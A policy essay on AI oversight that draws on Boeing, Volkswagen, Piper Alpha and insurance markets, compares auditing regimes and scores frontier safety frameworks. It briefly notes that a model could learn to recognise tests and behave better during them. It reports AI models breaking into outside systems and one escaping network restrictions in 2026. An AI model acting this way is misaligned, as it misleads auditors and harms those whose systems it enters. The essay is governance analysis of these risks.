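Boeing knew considerably more about the 737 MAX than the FAA did. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which one of the company's own pilots took about ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and considered the result catastrophic. The design assumed that pilots would react much faster. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee listed a "culture of concealment" among the main causes.

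Knowledge of the danger was scattered across Boeing, and some of the people who signed the documents did not have it. The committee found, for example, that the chief engineer of the MAX programme had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. An auditor who interviews only senior staff at an AI developer could likewise get sincere answers that are wrong.

The FAA's main problem was therefore that it knew less than Boeing, and its limited staff made this worse. Delegating certification work to Boeing's employees did not solve the problem, because they were better placed than FAA staff to notice a fault but had more to lose by reporting it. An assessor embedded at an AI developer would have some of the same access, but should not be employed by the developer.

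Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that, after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. These tests were part of approving the aircraft to fly again. By then everyone involved knew which system had failed and how many people had died. If a company can influence tests even then, an AI regulator should be careful about letting a developer help run a retest after an incident.

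### A test that the product could recognise

Volkswagen's regulators had a much easier standard to check, because American law limited the nitrogen oxides a car could emit and a laboratory could measure them. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the laboratory test and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

The regulators' readings were accurate, but the car they tested behaved differently from the ones on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable equipment. The regulators mainly lacked information about ordinary use, rather than expertise, and an outsider could collect that information without the company's help.

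This is encouraging for publicly released AI models, which outsiders can test under ordinary conditions from an ordinary account. It is much less encouraging for models that a developer uses only internally, because outsiders have no such access. A model might also learn to recognise a test and behave better during it without anyone at the company intending this, so the results could mislead an auditor even if the developer is honest.

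### A hazard that hardly anyone understood

In the 1990s New Zealand replaced many of its detailed building rules with a performance-based code. Among other things, the code required buildings to keep out water that would damage them. Thousands of houses with new styles of cladding then let in rain and held it against their timber frames, which rotted.

Official building inspectors and private certifiers had approved these houses based on plans and site visits. Some builders surely cut corners, but there is little sign that the industry as a whole knew the designs would fail and hid it. The knowledge gap between the builders and their overseers was therefore smaller than at Boeing or Volkswagen. Closing it would not have been enough, because both sides needed to know more about how the new walls coped with years of rain.

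Akinbami, drawing on work by the political scientist Peter May, uses the leaky buildings as an example of what can go wrong when a regulator holds firms accountable for results. The results can be difficult or impossible to predict, and the flexibility of such a regime can let an industry gain influence over its regulator in subtler ways than before.

The speed of construction also mattered, because rot takes years to appear and builders repeated the same design on house after house in the meantime. Approving a limited number of buildings with the untested method and waiting a few winters would have been safer. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to release a model to a small group of users first, though that would only reveal harms that appear quickly and on a small scale.

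### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

British offshore oil is the usual example of an outcome-based regime that improved safety. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. A government inspector had visited shortly before, but Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought the inspections were too superficial to test safety properly.

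Cullen recommended that every operator write a safety case for each installation and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. The government adopted this approach and moved responsibility for safety from the energy department, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

Britain has not had another platform disaster on that scale. Many people credit safety cases with making the industry safer, but nobody can separate their effect from that of other changes at the time. Operators also had a new regulator and new emergency valves on their pipelines, and the 167 deaths had presumably made managers more careful regardless of the law.

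The absence of another such disaster since then is also weak evidence that the reforms worked. If the old regime would have produced one every 25 years on average, the chance of going 30 years without another would have been about 30% even if the reforms had achieved nothing (e^(−30/25) ≈ 0.30). Counts of smaller oil and gas leaks could show a trend, but not which reform caused it.

The reform probably helped, because it made operators think about major accidents and gave the regulator an argument to challenge instead of a list of items to tick. Reviewers could also check operators' claims against the great deal that engineers already knew about how gas leaks, burns and explodes, an advantage that AI safety cases lack. The offshore record is therefore a good reason to try safety cases for AI, but it is not much evidence that reviewers could tell a sound one from a merely plausible one.

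### Judging a regime by its disasters

Inquiries into failures are a biased sample because they leave out the aircraft that flew safely. The House committee wrote that two crashes of a compliant aircraft were "clear evidence" that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The crashes show that the system could approve a dangerous design, but not how often it did so. The FAA had historically maintained an excellent safety record, according to the inspector general, and delegation may also be responsible for much of that record.

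Hindsight causes a related problem, because investigators who know how a story ended can pick out the warnings that mattered. Suppose 21 of 100 banks rely heavily on wholesale funding, and one of those 21 fails. An inquiry will naturally treat the reliance as an obvious warning. But a supervisor who had acted on it beforehand would have been right about one bank in 21, or about 5%. That may still justify asking questions of all 21, though probably not closing them. In *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, the finance professor Varma similarly objected to the FSA's published summary, saying that it is always possible to criticise supervisors with hindsight.

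Investigators may also have their own interests. The FSA's auditors were reviewing their own employer, and Democratic staff wrote the House report. The Senate investigators said that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. Claims made by only one investigator deserve more caution than those on which investigators with different interests agree, as the inspector general and the House committee did about the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing.

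The FSA's auditors compared the supervision of Northern Rock with that of five other firms, a step most inquiries omit, and found it at the extreme end of the range. This makes it much more credible that the bank's supervision was unusually bad, rather than typical of the FSA. But the auditors did not compare the firms' outcomes, and RBS also failed, though it received far more supervisory attention than Northern Rock.

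An AI regulator could improve on this by commissioning regular reviews of decisions that have not led to harm. Each year, outside investigators could choose a few model releases at random and reconstruct what the developer knew, what it told the regulator, and what the regulator concluded from it. They would need the kind of power to obtain documents that a public inquiry has. The regulator would also have to record its reasons for each decision at the time, before anyone knew how the release would turn out.

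## Comparing industries: government supervisors, private auditors and insurers

Governments have made very different choices about who audits an industry. American officials take part in testing new aircraft, while private accounting firms check company accounts. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine such arrangements to work out who should audit frontier AI developers. Eight are American, and the ninth is the European Union's system for large online platforms.

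### Who audits in nine industries

Stein and colleagues rated each case low, medium or high on seven factors, using rough proxies. They estimated the uncertainty of the risk from the length of the relevant technical standards and the share still in draft, harm to outsiders from Britain's official register of national risks, and public concern from the number of Google News results. They grouped four of the factors as "criticality": uncertainty, harm to outsiders, the cost of checking a firm's claims, and the sensitivity of the information.

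Each criticality score below is the average of their ratings on those four factors, counting low as 1 and high as 3. The last column shows their estimate of the staff an industry would need at the same ratio if its revenue were $25 billion, their figure for American generative AI in 2024.

| What the auditors check | Criticality | Who does most of the auditing | Government audit staff | Staff for a $25 billion industry |
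|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft safety | 2.5 | Government, at every step | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.5 | Government, with some evidence from the operator | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Medical devices | 2.25 | Government | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | 1.75 | Private firms, which the government checks | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.5 | Private firms | Under 30 | Under 30 |

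Public bodies do more of the auditing in highly critical industries. They also do more where a few firms dominate the market, because there are fewer audits to do.

This comparison covers who audits, not how well they do it. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure effectiveness and assumed it depends largely on matching the auditor to the risk. The aircraft safety regime is at the top of the table, but it approved the 737 MAX.

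The comparison also doesn't establish how much government auditing AI needs, because the ranking isn't much use until someone decides how dangerous the models are. Across all seven factors, Stein and colleagues put advanced AI anywhere between 1.7, below the cybersecurity of power grids, and 2.86, above that of nuclear plants.

Their estimate that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of audit staff is even rougher, as they acknowledge. If AI revenue grew tenfold, scaling staff by revenue would require ten times as many auditors, even if the same few companies were building the same number of models.

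### A three-step logic for AI

Stein and colleagues turn the comparison into a procedure for choosing an auditor:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If it is critical, the auditor must be independent, meaning a public body or a firm that a public body appoints. A firm that the developer chooses is acceptable only if people understand the risk well and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of audits favours private firms.
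3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers.

They apply this separately to different parts of an AI audit. Public bodies should take part directly in testing models for critical risks when testers need to see inside the model or handle dangerous information. Private firms under public oversight could check a developer's governance, most of its security, and its scores on standard tests.

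Stein and colleagues estimate that documenting a developer's internal procedures might take one to three people two to eight weeks, while having experts test one model for dangerous abilities could take 10 to 100 people one month.

In aviation, medical products and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies first learned from continued access to companies' information. This let them write more standardized guidelines and, over time, leave more of the auditing to private firms. Handing AI audits to a private market now would do so before the government has learned enough to tell a good audit from a bad one.

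### Government supervisors

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes that governments supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. Supervisors could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at any level without opening a formal investigation. They could also choose their response, from informal advice to delaying a launch or, in an extreme case, revoking a licence. The law would forbid a company to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless it accepted supervision.

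The best argument for government supervision is that supervisors would see what outsiders can't, including capabilities a developer hasn't announced and how it uses its own models internally. They could act on what they saw without waiting for a new rule. While the evidence of danger was thin, they might do little more than spread good safety practices among developers.

In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Bennett considers it optional for supervisors to have desks inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. It is more important that the same people follow one company continuously and come to know it well. Bennett finds finance a more useful comparison than nuclear power, and treats regulatory capture as the main problem.

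In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as an industry bending its regulation to serve private interests over public ones. Wills worries about a mild form in which supervisors become too deferential, especially when the companies pay far more than the government. Supervisors who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to annoy it. Supervisors may also come to rely on the developer's engineers to explain what the test results mean.

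Wills replies that agencies can offer public service and real authority instead of money. These may well attract good people for a few years but are less likely to keep them for ten. A rule against staff moving straight to a supervised company would reduce the temptation but make recruitment harder.

Supervisors can also fail without being captured by the industry they oversee. Inspectors in American meat plants had access but not enough expertise, and the Financial Services Authority had access to the largest British banks but seldom challenged them.

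Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that governments should use supervision only if no other approach would achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it. The last condition is the least certain for AI.

### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them, on the premise that governments will never be good at inventing tools to control AI. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for the AI developer Anthropic. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one and switch. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on safety, because any that missed the government's outcomes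 could lose its licence.

One example is the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. The government would license firms whose testing "warrants high confidence" that determined attackers could not get such help from the model. A panel of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise its view as methods improved. Someone in government would therefore still have to judge whether a testing firm, rather than a model, was adequate.

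Private regulators could attract talent and money that a government agency could not. An engineer who would never join an agency might start a testing company, and investors might pay for tools that no public budget would cover. The government would also have fewer organizations to oversee. Hadfield and Clark imagine five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

That advantage disappears with frontier AI, where five verifiers might serve five developers. Each verifier would have one client on average and could hardly afford to lose it. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition is difficult to sustain when only two or three companies build a type of AI, and that the government would need its own technical experts to check the verifiers.

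The nonprofit Fathom promotes a voluntary version that uses independent verification organisations (IVOs). In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This protection gives developers a reason to join but weakens their incentive to do more than the certificate requires.

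### The credit rating agencies

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl objects that governments have tried something like IVOs before. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. If an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. The agencies had government approval, as IVOs would. But the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, while a strict agency lost business immediately.

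The incentive could be even worse for rare disasters. Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from a developer whose model has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. If the verifier fails the model, it loses the contract. If it passes the model and the catastrophe happens, it goes bankrupt and its owners lose $50 million. Passing the model therefore costs the owners an expected $500,000 a year, a twentieth of the fee.

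Hadfield and Clark point out that the rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight, whereas private AI regulators would have to answer to a licensing body. This distinction is fair, but Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that verifiers are hired to supply missing expertise, and that a body able to second-guess them would need that same expertise.

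Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, and it was one of the reforms that together made auditors in Gujarat more honest. Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. It would end competition for clients, but verifiers could still compete if the regulator gave more work to those that found the most planted faults. Developers could still pay, through a common fund. Brundage has also suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule that developers "can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

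Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield defend the model in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They start from several hacking incidents in the summer of 2026, in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. The public learned of these incidents because the developers chose to disclose them. Freedman and Hadfield argue that legally requiring verification would create a profession of verifiers outside the developers. They believe much of the talent already exists in testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and in security and audit firms.

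This is a good case for having some outside check, but it doesn't answer Scholl's complaint about who chooses the verifier. Skilled verifiers could still learn that strictness loses them clients. The defence would be much stronger if its proponents no longer let developers choose their verifier.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, would replace the verifier with an insurer. Developers would have to carry insurance against the harm they cause to others. An insurer that misjudged a developer would pay for it in claims, so it would have a reason to assess the risk accurately, monitor the developer, and demand changes as a condition of cover. In the earlier example, an insurer with a $2 billion policy on the developer would expect to pay $20 million a year in claims if the catastrophe used up the whole policy, which is 40 times what leniency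 costs the verifier.

Fire insurers backed the creation of Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing company, in 1894 because they needed honest advice about electricity and they lost money when buildings burned.

The government's task would also look easier. It would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, and neither requires judging whether a model is safe. But as Weil and Arnold (2025) pointed out in comments on California's draft report on frontier AI, insurance is unlikely to work without liability, because a developer that owes nothing for a disaster has no liability to insure.

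Insurance also creates moral hazard, where people take less care when someone else will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because ordinary market pressure does least to prevent those.

If the law required many companies to insure against many small harms, Trout expects that insurers would compete for customers, do little analysis and learn the right price only from losses. Trout also expects that the largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to hold perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, and would ban captives.

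Weil expects competition to push insurers towards accurate prices, while Trout fears underpricing and prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. An insurer that covers a whole industry also has more reason to fund safety research. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI compares it to one that covers a whole neighbourhood, which gains when a fireproof house protects the houses next door.

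Trout's argument is stronger for rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). A manager who set premiums far too low would probably win customers, appear successful and retire before anyone discovered the mistake.

A mutual could also draw on the people who know most about frontier AI, because rival developers would share its losses. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues similarly for holding all developers partly liable for a catastrophe any one of them causes, which would give each a reason to monitor the others. Developers might still be reluctant to show one another how their models work.

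### Pricing a risk that has no loss record

Insurers have often sold cover before they had much data, and Weil gives satellites, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors as examples. For AI, an insurer could look at a model's training compute, its test results and how widely the developer releases it, then charge extra for any remaining uncertainty. Developers could lower their premiums by making their systems easier to assess.

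Nuclear power offers the most encouraging evidence for insurers. Trout describes a 1981 study that found that insurers' premiums implied one serious reactor accident every 400 reactor-years, while the latest government-commissioned estimate was one every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer.

The risk implied by nuclear insurers' premiums is weaker evidence of their foresight than it looks. The study came two years after the Three Mile Island accident, so the premiums may already have reflected a loss. Premiums include profit and a margin for caution, which would make the implied risk look higher. Insurers also capped their losses, and the government backed them.

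Elsewhere, insurers have done well with dangers they had anticipated but badly with others. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped with COVID-19, but business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout reasonably adds that governments had not foreseen these events either.

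Prices for AI catastrophe cover today would mostly reflect insurers' caution. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest they would charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies, and might refuse to cover much more than $500 million. If half of the AI premium went towards claims, which is a normal target, the price would imply a full payout every 20 to 33 years, a rate no one has evidence for.

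Cautious pricing could still discourage reckless growth, but it won't improve safety much unless careful developers pay less than careless ones. Cybersecurity insurers have struggled to set prices this way. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers of businesses that use AI likewise cannot see which models a customer runs or whether its controls exist. Some large insurers have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*.

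Weil accepts that insurance cannot price the most extreme catastrophes. An insurer can lose no more than its own capital, so it would have little more reason than a paid auditor to think about damage beyond that amount. Weil therefore wants public oversight for those risks, and penalties for insurers that publish false assessments. In Trout (2024), the government itself would insure those risks and charge developers a fee for each training run, which would again require officials who can judge the risk.

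Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. This is probably true of security and containment, but Norway's offshore surveys give reason to doubt that it is true of such precautions in general.

### Where the capability gap would go

Each model closes part of the gap between the developer and its overseer, and moves other parts somewhere else.

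| | Government supervisor | Licensed verifier | Compulsory insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expertise** | Narrows slowly, if the agency can keep its staff | Narrows at the verifier, but the licensing body still has to judge the verifier's work | Moves to the insurer, which must hire or contract the specialists |
| **Information** | Mostly closes, through legal powers | Closes only if the law guarantees access; otherwise the client decides what to show | Narrows, since an insurer can refuse cover, but only for what it thinks to ask about |
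| **Resources** | Remains, unless the government pays far more than usual | Narrows, because developers pay, though at a cost to independence | Narrows for insurable losses and remains for the largest |
| **Speed** | Narrows, because supervisors watch continuously and need no new rule to act | Narrows for testing, but licensing criteria may lag | Narrows if a new training run or major release triggers a fresh assessment |

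Governments can combine these models, as they have for nuclear power. American plants have resident government inspectors, and the specialist insurer American Nuclear Insurers sends its own engineers to rate each site. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the government's findings and with a safety index from the industry's own institute. All three can draw on well-understood physics, so their agreement is fairly reassuring.

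For AI, the supervisor, the verifier and the insurer would differ in what they could see and in who paid them, so one might well report a fault that another had a reason to ignore. But they would all recruit from the same small group of specialists, so they could easily miss the same faults.

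## Scoring the published frontier safety frameworks

A supervisor, a verifier and an insurer would probably all begin with the developer's frontier safety framework. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have based legal duties on these frameworks, and several research groups have graded them. The grades are a good test of how much an outsider can learn from a developer's promises alone.

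### How a framework works

OpenAI's framework has the usual parts. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying its thresholds in November 2026.

OpenAI first chooses which risks to track most closely. It has three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible, according to Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

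OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds for each risk, High and Critical, and staff test models against them. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Staff report the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, can accept or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

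*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes similar parts in Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation, and leaves decisions to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions, then shared them with the board and a separate trust.

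### What an auditor could check

OpenAI promises to compile its test results "into a Capabilities Report that is submitted to the SAG", the Safety Advisory Group. An auditor can ask for the report, confirm that the group received it, and compare the report's date with the model's release date.

The promise to minimise risks "sufficiently" is much harder to audit. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released them in November 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. To decide whether OpenAI kept its promise, an auditor would have to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable, because "sufficiently" does not specify this.

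Some clauses are impossible to breach. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework says the company's safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The company would comply even if it never updated one, so an auditor's finding of compliance would be uninformative.

### A rubric that nobody has to average

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators. Graders score each criterion from A to F.

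| What the grader asks | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff responsible |
| Can outsiders confirm either of these? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

The first row is an adequacy review, and the second is a forecast of compliance. Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to grade frameworks, but they do not grade any real ones. The three are a survey of experts, an audit with access to confidential information, and a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then grade again. They warn that graders may disagree because the criteria are abstract, and that few people have the expertise to grade credibly.

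They also advise against a single overall grade. If an A is worth five points and an F zero, a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would average 3.6, between a B and a C, even though following it would not keep anyone safe. They mention multiplying the three category scores as one alternative, so that a zero for effectiveness makes the whole grade zero.

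### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

SaferAI, the organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, graded real frameworks. It took its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The four groups of criteria in the table count equally.

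| | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Cohere (the lowest) | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
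| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row shows the score a company would get if it adopted the best clause any of the 12 had written on each subject. That score is three times the median, so most companies could promise a good deal more by using clauses that others have already written.

The imaginary company does best on governance, where banks and airlines have long used risk committees and internal auditors. It does worst on analysing risks, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. An adequacy reviewer needs this part of a framework to be strong, but Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for it may not exist yet.

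The gaps in the frameworks are the most useful result. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero for commitments to look for risks they had not already listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A compliance review would not reveal these omissions, but anyone can check them by reading the frameworks.

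The rankings are much less reliable. Anthropic leads OpenAI because of its governance score, and OpenAI would come first if governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%. A different grader could also change the order. If a second grader had scored OpenAI one 25-point step higher on a tenth of equally weighted criteria, its total would have risen by 2.5 points, more than enough to overtake Anthropic.

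One SaferAI researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest. Two more reviewed every score, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it did not test whether raters agree, because they would first have to score separately, as in the Australian nursing-home study. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so another team could fairly easily score the same frameworks without looking at SaferAI's scores or reasons, and then compare the results.

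Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the third-ranked framework, that of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. A framework written with help from the graders may well fit their criteria unusually closely, though this does not mean the score is wrong.

### Other graders, other rankings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts give companies letter grades. Stelling and colleagues compare their own study with an edition of the index that has 33 indicators in six domains and covers much more than frameworks. In 2025 no company earned better than a C+.

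The index rates Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead. AI Lab Watch, a website that also scores developers, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, an even larger gap. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on some subjects, while the other assessments also count evidence such as safety research and published test results. Which company appears more careful therefore depends on whether the grader looks at promises or at a wider range of evidence.

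### What the text permits

Coggins and colleagues examined what OpenAI's framework lets each person at the company do, using a theory originally developed to explain how physical objects invite or prevent certain actions. They classified each provision by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows something, but did not score the framework.

They concluded that the framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and requires no tests. They also found that it encourages OpenAI to deploy models with a "Medium" ability to cause severe harm and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

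The finding that the framework demands nothing is less damning than it sounds, because this theory counts something as a demand only if nobody can work around it. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is only a PDF file, which people can always ignore, so every company's framework would fail this test.

The word "encourages" also seems too strong. The evidence for it is that OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its decisions. Dropping them permits the company to deploy models at those levels without extra safeguards, but doesn't obviously encourage it to.

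The finding about the chief executive is better supported. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and can make decisions without its participation. Yet SaferAI gave the same document 90% for board oversight, because the board can reverse a decision. Both readings are accurate, since the board may intervene but is not required to. A careful auditor would check how often it has intervened.

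### Conduct and risk

A high score shows that a company has written detailed promises. Stelling and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the promised processes. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic scored 75% on external audit for promising roughly annual outside reviews, although it limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

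Companies can also break their promises. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to share test results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because promises are easier to make with less at stake. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

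A company can also do more than its framework requires. In autumn 2026 OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past its network restrictions. Anthropic delayed early training of new models by six weeks, months after it had withdrawn its promise to pause. It said the decision was unrelated to any incident. A reader of the frameworks alone could not have predicted either decision.

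Scores are an even worse guide to risk, which depends on what a company's models can do. Cohere scored 8% and Anthropic 34%, but Anthropic builds far more capable models and so probably poses the greater risk of catastrophe.

Scores could still predict conduct, as safety certificates seem to predict fewer injuries in American workplaces. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies with higher scores keep more of their checkable promises. But with only 12 companies, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so researchers could easily miss a moderate relationship.

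### When the company can rewrite its criteria

An inspector who measures plants beside a railway can rely on the three-foot rule until the regulator changes it, but a frontier developer can change its own rules, and several have. The table shows some of the changes that Stelling and colleagues found between two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. We added the consequences for an auditor.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Consequence for an auditor |
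|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Progress well above 2020–2024 rates, "e.g. 2x" | Progress well above "historical rates" | There is no longer a number or a fixed baseline |
| Safety cases | Staff "will" update them through adversarial testing and new threat models | Staff "may" update them if monitoring suggests a need | Failing to update one is no longer a breach |
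| Who decides | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" | The text no longer shows whose approval to look for |
| Competitors | No provision | A release may be justified if it adds little risk compared with competitors' models | The answer depends on other companies' models, which the auditor may not be able to examine |

Stelling and colleagues accept that a company might simplify its public document while improving its internal practices. Some of the original thresholds may also have been badly chosen. But unless the company publishes a list of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can't tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment.

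The provision on competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose each developer may release a model up to 10% riskier than the most dangerous model already on the market. After eight releases at that limit, the risk would more than double (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), yet an auditor would have found every developer compliant.

A framework's score can also depend on which version the auditor uses. A draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded its cyberattack thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. xAI had broken no rule, since the draft was not yet in force, but an auditor who used the August text would have had no reason to mention any of this.

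### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had presented its policy as a "first-of-its-kind public commitment" not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed Anthropic's commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

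Version 2.2 already contained part of this argument. It said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had passed the same threshold, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The argument has some merit, but it is strongest when rivals are close behind and careless, and a company has an obvious interest in believing that they are. An auditor inside one developer would struggle to check whether that belief is correct.

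Unlike Google DeepMind and xAI, Anthropic published extensive reasoning with the change, which Stelling and colleagues treat as a better way to revise a framework. Outsiders could at least argue with the reasons, but publishing them did not make the new text easier to audit. If an auditor had found in January that Anthropic was training a model without the safeguards its policy required, that would probably have been a breach, but the same finding in March might not have been.

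*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also announced a rewrite of its framework in August 2026, after concluding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. The revision may well make the rules stricter, because at the same time OpenAI made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% extra computing. Still, a company that revises a rule just as a model may be reaching its highest threshold has a strong incentive to choose a rule it can meet.

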